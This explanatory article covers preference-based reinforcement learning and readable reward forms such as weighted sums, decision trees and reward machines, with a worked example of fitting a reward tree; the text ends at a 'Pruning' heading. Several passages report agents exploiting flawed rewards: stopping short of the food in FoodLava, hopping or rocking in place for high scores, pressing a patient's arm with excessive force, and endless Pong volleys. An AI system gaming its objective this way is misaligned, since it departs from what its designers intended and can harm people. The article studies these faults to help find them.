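# Interpretable preference-based reinforcement learning for debugging agent alignment

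## Learning an agent's objective from comparisons

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called the agent, by trial and error. A reward function scores each step the agent takes, and the training algorithm changes the agent's behaviour to increase the total score. In preference-based reinforcement learning, people compare pairs of recorded behaviours and say which is better, and another algorithm fits a reward function to their answers. The fitted function can differ from what those people intended, and the difference is hard to find when the function is a large neural network. Bewley and Lecue (2022), in *Interpretable Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Tree-Structured Reward Functions*, instead fitted decision trees, whose yes-or-no rules a person can read.

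FoodLava, one of the four test environments, is a square maze with "food" in one corner and "lava" along one side. The agent has to find its way round two walls to the food. In two runs it learned the way but sometimes stopped just short. Someone watching the agent would have to guess why, but the reward function showed the cause. Drawn over the floor plan of the maze, it was a set of coloured rectangles, each with one reward value. The rectangle with the highest value extended past the edge of the food, so the agent could earn the highest reward without reaching the food.

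### Objective, reward and return

A state is the agent's situation at one moment, and an action is what it does next. In FoodLava the state is a pair of coordinates and the action is a horizontal and a vertical velocity. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing: for each state, it gives the probability of every action. An episode in FoodLava lasts 200 steps, and the record of its states and actions is a trajectory. If r(s, a) is the reward for taking action a in state s, the return of a trajectory τ of T steps is the sum

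G(τ) = r(s₀, a₀) + r(s₁, a₁) + … + r(s_T−1, a_T−1)

and reinforcement learning looks for the policy with the highest average return. (Many algorithms also discount, which means that they count later rewards for a little less.)

The true objective is what the person wants, expressed as a judgement on whole trajectories. Bewley and Lecue call it fitness. The reward function stands in for it because the learning algorithm needs a signal at every step, and the person usually judges the whole trajectory. FoodLava is artificial enough that its designers could write the true objective down: +1 for each step in the food, −1 for each step in the lava, and 0 anywhere else. Suppose one agent spends the last 150 steps of an episode in the food, another spends them parked just below it, and neither touches the lava. Their true returns are 150 and 0. A learned reward whose top rectangle covers both places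 gives the two agents the same amount over those 150 steps. A learned reward is misaligned if it ranks some behaviours differently from the true objective.

### What goes wrong with rewards written by hand

Most designers still write the reward function themselves, and it is easy to get wrong even when every number looks sensible. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh et al., 2025) gives an example from driving. A safe drive has a return of 10, staying parked has 0 and a crash has −50, which is the order most people would choose. But a policy that drives safely on nine trips in ten and crashes on the tenth has an average return of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4. This is higher than the return for staying parked, so an agent with only these two options would learn the policy that sometimes crashes.

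*Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 19 publications on reinforcement learning for driving. In 13 of them, the reward function rewarded behaviour that usually accompanies good driving, such as keeping to the centre of the lane, when it should have measured outcomes. Designers use this practice, called reward shaping, because an agent learns slowly from a reward given only at the destination. But the behaviour they encourage is sometimes wrong. For example, one reward function penalised lane changes, which discouraged the car from moving away from a pedestrian who was behaving unpredictably.

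Reward functions are hard to design partly because of how designers work. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) observed that experts designing rewards judged the relative merit of single steps, although the agent maximises the sum of rewards over all steps. They also found that designers overfit rewards by tuning them until one particular learning algorithm does well. In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) add that designers have certain training scenarios in mind, and that the same reward can mislead the agent in environments they did not consider.

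Using a language model to write the reward has not removed the problem. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compares systems in which a language model writes the reward as program code and revises it after each training run. Two of its test tasks require a simulated humanoid to walk or crawl. On the environment's built-in reward, scripted policies that hop backwards or rock in place scored close to the best learned policies. In another task, where a robot arm scratches a patient's itch, a policy that scored well pressed on the patient's arm at one point with more than 3 kilonewtons, enough to cause severe pain.

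### Comparisons and scores

People can often recognise behaviour that they could neither demonstrate nor put into a formula. To learn from such judgements, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, chose comparisons mainly because they found people far more consistent when comparing two clips than when scoring one. Raters who compare clips don't have to keep a scoring scale steady from the first clip to the last.

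A score out of a hundred can carry much more information than a choice between two clips, which carries one bit. However, *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* (2014) found that, across a variety of tasks, scores were often significantly noisier per answer, and that comparisons gave more accurate estimates when their own noise was low enough.

*Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) argues for ratings instead, partly because each comparison provides so little information. It also cites user research in which people reported less mental effort when rating than when comparing. The argument for comparisons is therefore that they are less noisy than ratings, and its strength varies with the task. On simulated robots, where the size of the rewards varies a great deal, Christiano and colleagues found that fitting the reward to comparisons worked much better than fitting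 it to scores. Neither method did consistently better on Atari video games.

### Two models of a preference label

A preference label is a person's answer to the question which of two trajectories is better. To fit a reward function to such answers, an algorithm needs a formula that turns two returns into the probability of each answer. Two formulas are standard. The Bradley-Terry model, which Christiano and colleagues use, gives the probability that a person prefers trajectory A to trajectory B as

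P(A over B) = exp(G(A)) / (exp(G(A)) + exp(G(B))) = 1 / (1 + exp(G(B) − G(A)))

If A has a return of 3 and B a return of 2, the probability that A is preferred to B is 1 / (1 + e⁻¹), or 73%. In chess ratings, the gap in points between two players likewise corresponds to a probability that the stronger one wins.

Thurstone's model, which Bewley and Lecue use, starts from the idea that a person perceives the value of each trajectory with some normally distributed error. The probability is then

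P(A over B) = Φ((G(A) − G(B)) / σ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and σ is the standard deviation of the *difference* between the two perceived values. With σ = 1, the simplification known as Case V, returns of 3 and 2 give Φ(1), or 84%. (If each value had a variance of 1 on its own and the errors were independent, σ would be about 1.41 and the answer 76%.)

Both formulas depend only on the difference between the returns. Returns of 103 and 102 give the same probabilities as 3 and 2, so labels cannot determine the overall level of the reward, and Christiano and colleagues normalize theirs to an average of zero. Increasing the difference from 1 to 2 raises the probabilities to 88% and 98%.

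Both formulas approach certainty as the gap grows, but people still make mistakes when the answer is obvious. Christiano and colleagues therefore assume a 10% chance that the person answers at random, which caps any prediction at 95%. Bewley and Lecue treat no label as more than 90% certain. They first tried Bradley-Terry but dropped it because, with their fitting methods, a single mistaken label could dramatically reorder the trajectories. Thurstone's model also let them keep a variance for each part of the reward, and they use these variances to decide what to ask next.

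Both models also assume that a person values every step separately and adds the values up without error, which is harder to defend. Bewley and Lecue concede that they chose this assumption for mathematical convenience, even though people remember the end and the most intense moments of an experience best and may judge what an agent nearly did. A single return per trajectory also cannot represent circular preferences. *Reinforcement Learning with Pairwise Preferences in Long-Term Decision Problems* (Colaço Carr, Panangaden and colleagues, 2026) describes a person who compares robots on position, speed and stability and prefers whichever is better on two of the three. This person can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Pooled preferences can also be circular even when each individual is consistent, and most large collections of labels pool many people's answers.

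### The training loop

With a label model in hand, the procedure is a cycle:

1. The agent acts, and the program stores its trajectories.
2. The program selects pairs of trajectories, called queries, and a person labels them.
3. A fitting algorithm adjusts the reward function so that the label model assigns high probability to the answers the person gave.
4. A reinforcement learning algorithm trains the agent on the new reward function, which produces new trajectories for the first step.

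In the third step, Christiano and colleagues minimise the sum of −ln P over the recorded answers. In the example above, preferring the trajectory with return 3 adds −ln 0.73 = 0.31 to the sum. The opposite answer adds 1.31, which the algorithm can reduce by moving the two returns closer together or reversing their order.

Earlier researchers had run versions of this cycle on small problems, with rewards that were weighted sums of hand-picked quantities. Christiano and colleagues extended it to deep learning, using neural networks for both the policy and the reward. Their raters compared clips of one to two seconds and spent three to five seconds on each comparison. With 700 labels, the agents nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning on eight simulated robotics tasks. With 900 labels, which took less than an hour of raters' time, a one-legged robot learned to do backflips. Developers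 of language models now use the same design, called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), with a prompt and its answer in place of a trajectory. According to *Open Rubric System* (2026), the standard reward models in RLHF still compress pairwise preferences into one Bradley-Terry-style score.

The cycle runs only once in the offline setting. People label pairs from a fixed set of trajectories, the algorithm fits a reward, and the agent then trains on it. In the online setting, people keep labelling new trajectories that the agent produces as it learns. Offline collection is easier to organise. Bewley and Lecue could send a web survey to 62 people, while their online experiment needed one person, an author, to sit with the agent as it trained.

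If all the labels are collected at the start of training, the agent soon does things that nobody has labelled. Christiano and colleagues tested this approach, and some of the resulting Pong agents learned to avoid losing points but not to score, and kept up the same volley indefinitely. The early labels had covered only part of the objective, and further training on that part made the behaviour stranger.

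In many of these experiments, an oracle answers instead of a person. The oracle is a program with access to a known reward function, and it picks the trajectory with the higher total reward. Bewley and Lecue's oracle returns 0.9 or 0.1 for a clear winner and 0.5 for a tie. Oracles make runs easy to repeat and provide a true objective to check against, but they are more consistent than people. On the simulated robots, Christiano and colleagues found that human labels ranged from half as efficient as the oracle's to equally efficient, except on one task where human labels did better. On the game Qbert, agents trained on human labels never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of the game are confusing to judge.

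### Readable rewards and explained rewards

The cycle can use any kind of function as the reward. A neural network can represent almost any pattern in the labels, but readers can't interpret its parameters. Researchers have therefore applied explanation methods to trained reward networks, for example to estimate how much each input influences the output. This is called post hoc interpretability because the explanation is produced after training. It is separate from the network and may omit or misstate part of what the network computes.

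The alternative is intrinsic interpretability, which restricts the form of the function before fitting it. For example, the rectangles in FoodLava are the reward function itself, and the numbers on them are the rewards the agent received, so an error visible in the drawing is an error in the objective. The restriction may reduce accuracy, since a readable form cannot represent every pattern. Finding errors also still depends on the reader, who can tell that a rectangle is too large only if they know where the food ends.

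### Testing a learned reward against a known one

When an oracle supplies the labels, researchers can measure how close the learned reward comes to the true one. One common measure is rank correlation: order the same trajectories by true return and by learned return, and see how far the orders agree. Muslimani and colleagues use Kendall's tau-b,

τ = (P − Q) / √((P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y))

where P counts the pairs that both orders rank the same way, Q the pairs they rank in opposite ways, X the pairs tied only in the learned order and Y the pairs tied only in the reference order. The result runs from −1, for reversed orders, to 1, for identical ones. Their own reference is a person's ranking, so the measure also works where nobody knows the true reward.

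In a sample of three FoodLava trajectories, one might end in the food, another stop just below it and the third stay in the lava. If the oversized rectangle gives the first two equal returns, then P = 2, Q = 0, X = 1 and Y = 0, so τ = 2/√6, or about 0.82. This correlation is high even though the reward doesn't distinguish reaching the food from stopping below it. In a larger sample with few trajectories near the food, the same fault would barely lower τ.

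The other usual test is to train a new policy on the learned reward and measure its true return, preferably alongside that of an agent trained directly on the true reward. This catches faults that the agent exploits, but it is slow, and Muslimani and colleagues warn that it encourages designers to fit the reward to one algorithm and one environment configuration. A good result also does not prove that the two rewards agree. With 1,400 oracle labels, Christiano and colleagues' agents did slightly better on the robotics tasks than agents trained on the true reward, probably because the learned reward also gave credit for the steps leading up to success and was easier to learn from.

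The offline FoodLava run with an oracle shows that the two tests may reveal little by themselves. Bewley and Lecue found a clear positive correlation between true and learned returns, though it was noisier on the new agent's trajectories than on the labelled ones. The new agent's true return ended slightly below that of an agent trained on the true reward. Either many small faults in the reward or an agent that had not quite finished learning could explain both results. Drawing the rectangles showed that the top-valued one extended too far down, and the final trajectories showed agents stopping there.

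## Choosing a form of reward that people can read

The coloured rectangles of FoodLava are one of several readable forms of reward. These forms differ in what a reader can learn from them, which objectives they can represent and what a designer must provide before fitting starts. The example of a car that has to cross a city can illustrate each form.

### Weighted sums of features

A feature is a measurable quantity, such as the fuel that the car burns on one stretch of road. The simplest readable reward multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results:

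r(s, a) = w₁φ₁(s, a) + w₂φ₂(s, a) + … + w_p φ_p(s, a)

Here φ₁ to φ_p are the features and w₁ to w_p are their weights. The weights are the same at every step, so the return of a trip is the same weighted sum of its total fuel, total time and so on.

*Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2026) compares two routes by weighting their scores for time and fuel, which are negative because they are costs. A short route through the city centre scores −1.8 for time and −2.0 for fuel, and a highway route scores −2.1 and −1.2. If a driver gives time twice the weight of fuel, the city route has a return of 2 × (−1.8) − 2.0 = −5.6 and the highway has a return of 2 × (−2.1) − 1.2 = −5.4. The driver therefore prefers the highway, although it is slower and time has the larger weight, so the weights alone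 are not enough to predict the choice.

The weights also can't be interpreted without the units. If the times are in hours and someone converts them to minutes but leaves the weights at 2 and 1, the returns become −218 for the city and −253.2 for the highway, and the preference reverses. In their larger experiment, Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues put the features on similar scales by dividing each one by its total on the costliest path.

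A weighted sum needs little data because it has only one unknown per feature. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues prove that if the true reward is a weighted sum of p features, comparisons among p + 1 well-chosen trajectories can determine it exactly. Two features would need only three routes. But the proof assumes that each answer gives the exact strength of the preference as a number between 0 and 1, not just which route is preferred.

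The main weakness of a weighted sum is that it trades one feature against another at a fixed rate. Driving faster is good up to the speed limit and bad above it, and a single weight on speed can't represent both. The designer can add a feature for speed above the limit, but only after thinking of the problem.

### Named values and generated sub-rewards

Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues use the weighted sum as the top layer of a two-layer reward. The bottom layer has a separate reward function for each named value, such as sustainability, comfort or efficiency. To learn each function, their algorithm needs comparisons of trajectories on that value alone, including how strongly one beats the other. The top layer holds the weights a particular person gives to the values. The algorithm infers these weights from the person's choices of route, a method known as inverse reinforcement learning. Two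 drivers can then share a definition of sustainability but differ in how much they care about it.

They tested the method on Roadworld, a simulation of part of Shanghai's road network with 714 road segments. The learned policies chose the same routes as the simulated drivers, apart from ties, but the learned weights were sometimes wrong. One driver gave sustainability no weight, comfort 0.33 and efficiency 0.67. The algorithm's average estimates were 0.148, 0.405 and 0.447, so a reader would wrongly conclude that this driver cares somewhat about the environment. Roads that save fuel in this network also tend to save time, so different weights can produce the same routes, and the true weights can't be recovered from the routes alone. The error is harmless in Roadworld, but in a city where faster routes use more fuel, an agent with the learned weights might choose routes that the driver would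 reject.

A language model can also write several sub-reward functions from its prior knowledge of the task, and a fitting algorithm then learns from preference labels how much weight each should have. For the car, the sub-rewards might cover progress towards the destination, fuel and harsh braking. The designer no longer has to invent the features, and each function can contain thresholds and conditions that a plain feature lacks. But the labels correct only the weights, so if none of the functions takes account of pedestrians, the fitted reward won't either.

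### Hard decision trees

A reward tree replaces weights with yes-or-no tests. For the car, a small tree could test whether the road is residential and then compare the speed with a limit that depends on the answer. Its four leaves might be:

- residential street, at most 30 km/h: −2 per step
- residential street, above 30 km/h: −10 per step
- highway, at most 110 km/h: −1 per step
- highway, above 110 km/h: −5 per step

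All the rewards are negative, so the car gains nothing by dawdling. The tree represents what the single weight on speed could not, and it also lets the speed limit depend on the road. A reader can trace any reward to two answers and work out a trip's total by counting steps. For example, a trip with 10 slow steps on residential streets and 40 legal steps on the highway has a total reward of −20 − 40 = −60.

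Each test compares one quantity with one threshold, so every leaf is a box with sides parallel to the axes, like the rectangles in FoodLava. Some simple rules are awkward to express this way. For example, whether a car is following safely depends on both its speed and its distance from the car ahead. The boundary between safe and unsafe is a sloping line, which a tree can only approximate with a staircase of boxes. If the designer supplies the gap in seconds as a feature, one test is enough. The rewards also jump at the thresholds. In the tree above, the penalty per step at 111 km/h is five times the penalty at 109, but the same as at 200.

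Kalra and Brown (2023) point out in *Can Differentiable Decision Trees Enable Interpretable Reward Learning from Human Feedback?* that such boxes often work when the state has few dimensions but do not scale to inputs such as images. Hard trees also have to be fitted in several stages, because gradient descent, the standard way to train neural networks, can't be applied directly to a yes-or-no split.

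### Differentiable decision trees

Kalra and Brown's alternative is a tree whose tests give probabilities. For an input x, which describes the current state, internal node i sends x to the left with probability

p_i(x) = σ(β(x · w_i + b_i)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z)

The vector w_i contains one learned weight for each component of x, b_i is a learned offset, and β controls how sharp the decision is. For the highway test from the hard tree, x · w_i + b_i could equal 110 minus the speed. At 100 km/h and with β = 0.1, the probability of going left, to the leaf for legal driving, is then σ(1), or 0.73. With β = 1 it is σ(10), or more than 0.9999, and the node is practically a hard threshold.

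A tree of depth d has 2^d − 1 internal nodes and 2^d leaves. The probability of reaching a leaf, called its path probability, is the product of the branch probabilities leading to it. If the first node sends the car to the highway side with probability 0.98, the path probability is 0.98 × 0.73 = 0.72 for the legal highway driving leaf and 0.98 × 0.27 = 0.26 for the highway speeding leaf. The remaining 0.02 goes to the residential side, where almost all of it reaches the speeding leaf at this speed.

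Each leaf ℓ has a vector of learned parameters, which a softmax function turns into a probability distribution Q_ℓ. (Softmax exponentiates the parameters and divides each result by their sum.) The distribution applies to a list of rewards R that the designer supplies, and Kalra and Brown tried two versions of the list:

- A **multi-class leaf** has a fixed menu of permitted rewards, such as −10, −5, −2 and −1, and learns a probability for each.
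- An **interpolation leaf** has only a minimum and a maximum, such as −10 and −1, and learns a mixture of them. A mixture of 4/9 and 5/9 gives −5.

The tree's soft output is the average over all the leaves, weighted by path probability:

r(x) = Σ_ℓ P_ℓ(x) (Q_ℓ · R)

With the hard tree's leaf values, the car at 100 km/h receives a reward of 0.72 × (−1) + 0.26 × (−5) + 0.02 × (−10), or about −2.2.

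Training minimises the same Bradley-Terry loss that Christiano and colleagues use, but each return G is now the sum of the tree's soft outputs along a trajectory. Every operation from the input to the loss is differentiable, so gradient descent can adjust all the nodes and leaves at once.

After training, the designer chooses which output the agent receives. The hard output uses only the leaf with the highest path probability. An interpolation leaf returns its mixture, while a multi-class leaf returns its most probable reward value. In the example, the hard output is −1, and a reader can trace it to two decisions. The soft output, −2.2, is not the value of any leaf, but it changes gradually with speed, so the agent can learn from it before crossing a threshold. Kalra and Brown found that hard outputs worked well on their simpler tasks but seemed to hurt performance on Atari games, perhaps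 because the rewards became too sparse.

Switching to the hard output also changes the reward fitted to the labels. In a grid world made of images of the digits 0 to 9, the switch lowered an interpolation tree's agreement with held-out preferences from 91% to 82%. With the digits 0 to 3, the hard outputs of multi-class leaves were only ever 0 or 3, although 1 and 2 were also available values.

The nodes are harder to read than those of a hard tree because each can combine every component of the input. With two inputs, Kalra and Brown could draw a node as a heat map. For digit images, they switched pixels on and off and mapped the effect on the routing probability, or they sorted states by their probability of going left and examined the order. These are again post hoc explanations, but each covers only one node. The Atari nodes also contain a layer of image filters, which makes them even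 harder to read directly. Some leaves in the Atari trees were unreachable, so Kalra and Brown also tried a penalty that pushes each node to send inputs left and right equally often on average. Depth also makes a tree harder to read. Their tree for ten digits had 15 internal nodes, and they concede that it was hard to interpret exactly how it routed the images.

### Objectives that depend on order

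All the forms so far score each step separately and add up the scores, so the total doesn't depend on the order of the steps. Suppose the car has to fetch a key from an office and then open a garage. Both lie on a one-way loop of four road segments: office, bridge, garage, park. One trip covers the segments in that order, and another covers garage, park, office, then bridge. Only the first trip reaches the garage with the key, but both get the same total because they contain the same four steps.

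If the state records only the car's position, the two trips have the same return under any reward function that scores single steps, even a neural network. The Bradley-Terry and Thurstone models therefore both predict a 50% chance that a person prefers the first trip. Every label that favours the first trip adds −ln 0.5 = 0.69 to the Bradley-Terry loss, and fitting cannot reduce this.

One remedy is to record in the state whether the car has the key. A tree can then test for this and for whether the car is at the garage. A weighted sum of these two features can rank the first trip higher only by rewarding the car for every step on which it holds the key, which encourages it to collect the key and keep driving around. To avoid this, the sum needs a third feature that equals 1 only when the car is at the garage *with* the key.

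Designers don't always know in advance what to record. Early, Bewley and colleagues (2022), in *Non-Markovian Reward Modelling from Trajectory Labels via Interpretable Multiple Instance Learning*, let the reward depend on a hidden state h, which an update rule δ carries from step to step:

G(τ) = Σ_t r(s_t, a_t, h_t+1), where h_t+1 = δ(h_t, s_t, a_t)

In one of Early and colleagues' navigation tasks, a treasure is worth nothing until the agent has visited a key zone. In another, its value grows with the time the agent has spent in a charging zone. A recurrent neural network, which processes a trajectory one step at a time, learned the update rule and the reward together. They trained it on the total returns of trajectories, supplied by an oracle, rather than on comparisons. They limited h to two numbers so that they could plot it.

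The agent also needs the hidden state, because without it a car at a junction can't determine whether to head for the office or the garage. The hidden state can also represent something about the person judging the trajectory, such as how earlier events have changed their mood.

### Reward machines

A reward machine replaces the hidden vector with a small set of states that a person can inspect. *Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Policies* (2025) defines it by a finite set of machine states, a starting state, a list of possible events, a rule that gives the next machine state for each state and event, and a rule that gives the reward. The machine for the errand needs three states:

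| Machine state | Event | Next machine state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| No key | Car reaches office | Has key | 0 |
| No key | Car reaches garage | No key | 0 |
| Has key | Car reaches garage | Finished | 1 |

Every other event leaves the machine's state unchanged and gives no reward. The trip that starts at the office earns 1, and the trip that starts at the garage earns 0 unless it continues round the loop to the garage again. As with the hidden state, the agent has to receive the machine state along with its position.

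A reader can check such a table line by line, but someone has to provide the machine and a labelling function, which detects events such as "car reaches office" in the raw state. Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay (2026) call this potentially daunting in *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories*. Their method infers the machine from trajectories and information about the policy, without access to rewards or event labels. They demonstrated it on grid worlds.

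*Automata Learning from Preference and Equivalence Queries* (Hsiung, Biswas and Chaudhuri, 2023) presents REMAP, an algorithm that learns reward machines from comparisons. A teacher judges which of two event sequences is better, for example "office, garage" or "garage, office", or whether they are equal. The teacher compares the reward at the end of each sequence, whereas the preference labels described so far compare total reward. REMAP treats the reward after each sequence as an unknown, and each answer shows that two unknowns are equal or that one is larger. It merges the equal ones and collects more comparisons until it can build a machine from them, and then a constraint solver finds numbers that satisfy all the answers. The teacher then checks the complete machine and either accepts it or returns a sequence that the machine rewards incorrectly, along with the correct reward. After a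 correction, REMAP returns to the comparisons.

REMAP always finds the smallest correct machine if the teacher is consistent and checks the machines exactly. With n states and k possible rewards, it presents at most n + k − 1 machines, so four states and two rewards require at most five. Hsiung and colleagues confirmed this on 14 tasks, such as delivering coffee and mail in an office or making tools in the right order, but their teacher was a program. A person could answer the comparisons but would sometimes be inconsistent, a problem Hsiung and colleagues leave to future work. A person also couldn't realistically check a machine exactly, because that means covering every possible sequence of events. When the program instead tested each machine on random sequences, the chance of ending with the right one approached 100% as the number of tests grew.

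In *RLAF*, Alinejad, Velasquez and colleagues (2025) instead derive preferences from the machine. A person specifies the stages of the task without numerical rewards, and the resulting automaton ranks trajectories. One version of the ranking counts the subgoals that a trajectory completes in the right order and uses the distance to the next subgoal to separate similar cases. An algorithm then fits a reward function to these rankings. In the errand example, a trip that collects the key would rank above one that does not, and among trips with the key, those that end closer to the garage would rank higher. The designer doesn't have to choose a number for each stage, but still has to define the stages and the event detector correctly.

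A correct machine can also contain lines that have no effect in its environment. Xu, Gavran and colleagues (2019) note in *Joint Inference of Reward Machines and Policies for Reinforcement Learning* that several machines can encode the same reward function in a given environment, because they differ only on event sequences that never occur there. A machine for the errand might give any reward for reaching the office and the garage at the same moment. This line would be harmless while the two are in separate places, but it could give the agent the wrong reward if the office moved into the garage building.

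### What the parts are made of

All these forms are compositional, meaning that a reader can work out the whole reward from its parts. In a weighted sum, the contributions of the features add up at every step. In a hard tree, exactly one leaf applies at each step, and the tests on the path to that leaf define when it applies. A differentiable tree with soft output has the same parts but mixes all the leaves at every step, so a reader can't attribute the reward to a single leaf. With named values, features combine into values, which then combine into the final reward. Reward machines are composed over time, with each stage having its own rewards.

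A reward with few parts is still unreadable if nobody can tell what each part measures. In a second experiment, Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues simulated firefighters with two values, professionalism and proximity, where proximity means saving as many lives as possible even under hard conditions. The weights on the two values are easy to read, but the reward function for each value is a neural network with three hidden layers. The networks reproduced more than 98% of the true preferences in the tests, but a reader has to run the proximity network to find out when proximity favours entering a burning building.

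The name of a reward term can mislead readers even when its function is simple. In Roadworld, the "comfort" score is lower on roads with faster traffic, so a driver with a high weight on comfort prefers slower roads. A reader might expect the score to measure smooth surfaces or gentle bends instead. Names can also mislead in sub-rewards named by a language model, in the event detectors of reward machines, and in concept bottlenecks, which are networks that compute named concepts before computing a score.

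### Criteria for choosing

| Form | What a person can read off | What it can express | What someone must supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | Rate of exchange between features | Constant trade-offs | Features on known scales |
| Named values | A person's priorities | Constant trade-offs between values | Value names and comparisons on each value |
| Generated sub-rewards | Each function and its weight | Whatever the functions cover | A language model and someone to check its functions |
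| Hard tree | The rule behind each reward | Thresholds and exceptions | Features that make sense one at a time |
| Differentiable tree | Routing at each node, if the tree is small | Smooth or sloping boundaries, some image inputs | Range or menu of rewards, depth |
| Reward machine | Stages of the task | Order and history | Event detector, and often the machine |

The first thing to settle is whether the person's judgement depends on what happened earlier. If it does, the state has to record that history or the reward needs a memory, because more labels can't supply the missing information. The second is whether the available features mean something to the reader. When the input is an image, it may be better to build and test detectors for a few meaningful quantities than to hope that the nodes of a tree will be readable.

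When the features are good and the reward doesn't depend on the order of events, a weighted sum is the natural starting point. A tree is worth the extra complexity when the objective contains limits or exceptions. Designers should also set a maximum size, since a tree too large to read in full has little advantage over a network. The agent should train on the same output that the reader inspects. If it trains on the soft output of a differentiable tree, a reader who checks only the most likely leaves is checking a different reward from the one used in training.

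## Fitting a reward tree to comparisons

A preference label applies to a whole trajectory, but a reward tree assigns a reward to every step. To fit the tree, an algorithm must choose the tests, set the reward in each leaf and decide how much each step contributed to the label. Bewley and Lecue do these tasks one at a time, and a reader can follow the calculation by hand with just three made-up trajectories.

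Trajectories A, B and C have 10 steps each. A person compares A with B and B with C, and the labels are 0.9 and 0.8. Each label is the probability that the first trajectory of the pair is better. (The people in Bewley and Lecue's survey did not have to think in probabilities. They gave ratings from 0 to 10, and the program converted these to labels between 0.9 and 0.1.)

### Why an exact fit is out of reach

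Let N_xi be the number of steps that trajectory i spends in leaf x, r_x the reward in that leaf and v_x the variance of that reward. The return of trajectory i is then G_i = Σ_x N_xi r_x. Under Thurstone's model, a label y_ij implies a gap of Φ⁻¹(y_ij) standard deviations between the two returns, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. The best tree is the one that minimises the labelling loss:

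L = Σ_(i,j) [Φ⁻¹(y_ij) − (G_i − G_j) / σ_ij]², where σ_ij² = Σ_x (N_xi − N_xj)² v_x

The main obstacle is choosing the tests. Gradient descent can't adjust them, because the loss changes only in jumps as a threshold moves. There are also too many possible trees to try them all. The offline FoodLava experiment had 400 trajectories of 200 steps, with four coordinates per step. That gives up to 320,000 candidates for one test and about 100 billion for a sequence of two. The final tree had nine leaves, so it had eight tests. The leaves also interact, because changing one leaf's reward affects the prediction for every pair of trajectories that spend different amounts of time there.

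Bewley and Lecue therefore solve a series of easier problems and use the labelling loss only at the end, to decide how large the tree should be.

### Estimating the quality of each trajectory

The first of these problems ignores the individual steps. It gives each trajectory one unknown quality, μ, and assumes that every σ is 1. Each label then becomes an equation:

μ_A − μ_B = Φ⁻¹(0.9) = 1.282

μ_B − μ_C = Φ⁻¹(0.8) = 0.842

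These equations fix only the differences. If the average is zero, the estimates are 1.135 for A, −0.147 for B and −0.988 for C.

With hundreds of labels, the equations usually contradict each other. The algorithm then uses least squares, which finds the estimates with the smallest total squared error. In matrix form the solution is

μ̃ = (MᵀM)⁻¹ Mᵀ Φ⁻¹(y)

Each row of M stands for one label and has 1 for the first trajectory, −1 for the second and 0 for the others. The inverse exists only once a convention such as the zero average has fixed the level. The comparisons also have to connect all the trajectories. If a person compared A only with B, and C only with D, the labels would not determine how A and B rank against C and D. Bewley and Lecue prevent this by including a trajectory from an earlier comparison in every query after the first.

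Labels must be capped at 0.9 because Φ⁻¹(1) is infinite, but the cap distorts the estimates. Suppose the person also compares A with C and is certain that A is better. The first two labels imply a gap of 2.123 between A and C, while the capped label implies only 1.282, so the labels conflict even though the person was consistent. Least squares spreads this discrepancy evenly, so each of the three fitted gaps differs by 0.28 from the gap its label implies, and the estimates become 0.854, −0.147 and −0.708.

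### Giving every step an equal share

The next problem is temporal credit assignment, which means working out how much each step contributed to the quality of its trajectory. The labels contain no direct information about this, so Bewley and Lecue give every step the same share, μ̃_i / T, where T is the number of steps. In the example with two labels, each step of A gets 0.1135, each step of B gets −0.0147 and each step of C gets −0.0988. The reward in a leaf is the average share of the steps inside it, and the variance measures how much those shares differ:

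r_x = Σ_i N_xi (μ̃_i / T) / Σ_i N_xi

v_x = Σ_i N_xi (μ̃_i / T − r_x)² / Σ_i N_xi

The tree starts as a single leaf with all 30 steps. Its reward is 0, and the sum of the squared differences between the shares and this reward is 0.229. Now suppose that a test, "near the goal", divides the steps as follows:

| Leaf | Steps from A | Steps from B | Steps from C | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near | 8 | 4 | 1 | 0.058 |
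| Far | 2 | 6 | 9 | −0.044 |

The reward in the near leaf is (8 × 0.1135 − 4 × 0.0147 − 1 × 0.0988) / 13. With two leaves, the squared error falls from 0.229 to 0.152.

The algorithm grows the tree by trying every leaf, every coordinate and every recorded value as a threshold, then making the split that reduces the squared error most. A test that put five steps from each trajectory on each side would leave both rewards at 0 and the error at 0.229, so the algorithm would choose the goal test. Splitting one leaf does not affect the rewards in the others, so the search is the same as fitting an ordinary regression tree in which each step is a data point with the target μ̃_i / T, and standard software does this quickly.

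### Why the gaps shrink

The predicted return of A is 8 × 0.0577 − 2 × 0.0441 = 0.37. For B and C it is −0.03 and −0.34. The order is right, but the gap between A and B has shrunk from 1.28 to 0.41, and the gap between B and C from 0.84 to 0.31.

The gaps shrink because the leaves mix steps from different trajectories. Five of the 13 steps in the near leaf come from B and C, and they pull its reward down. Two of A's own steps are in the far leaf, where most of the steps come from worse trajectories. Written out in full, A's predicted return is

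0.516 μ_A + 0.317 μ_B + 0.167 μ_C

Each trajectory's predicted return is a weighted average of this kind, so it moves towards the estimates of the other trajectories that share its leaves. A larger tree mixes the trajectories less, so it shrinks the gaps less. If every trajectory had its own leaves, the gaps would not shrink at all, but the tree would only have memorised the data.

The shrinkage matters little to the agent, because multiplying all the rewards by the same positive number does not change which policy is best. It would matter more for predicting labels if σ were fixed at 1, because the shrunken gaps would then give probabilities of 66% for A over B and 62% for B over C. But the labelling loss calculates σ from the leaf variances, which are 0.0054 for the near leaf and 0.0048 for the far leaf. This gives a σ of 0.404 for A and B and 0.303 for B and C, so both gaps are about 1.01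 standard deviations and both pairs get a probability of about 84%, compared with the original labels of 90% and 80%. This tree has to give both pairs the same probability, because A, B and C differ only in how many of their steps fall in the near leaf instead of the far leaf.

### Pruning

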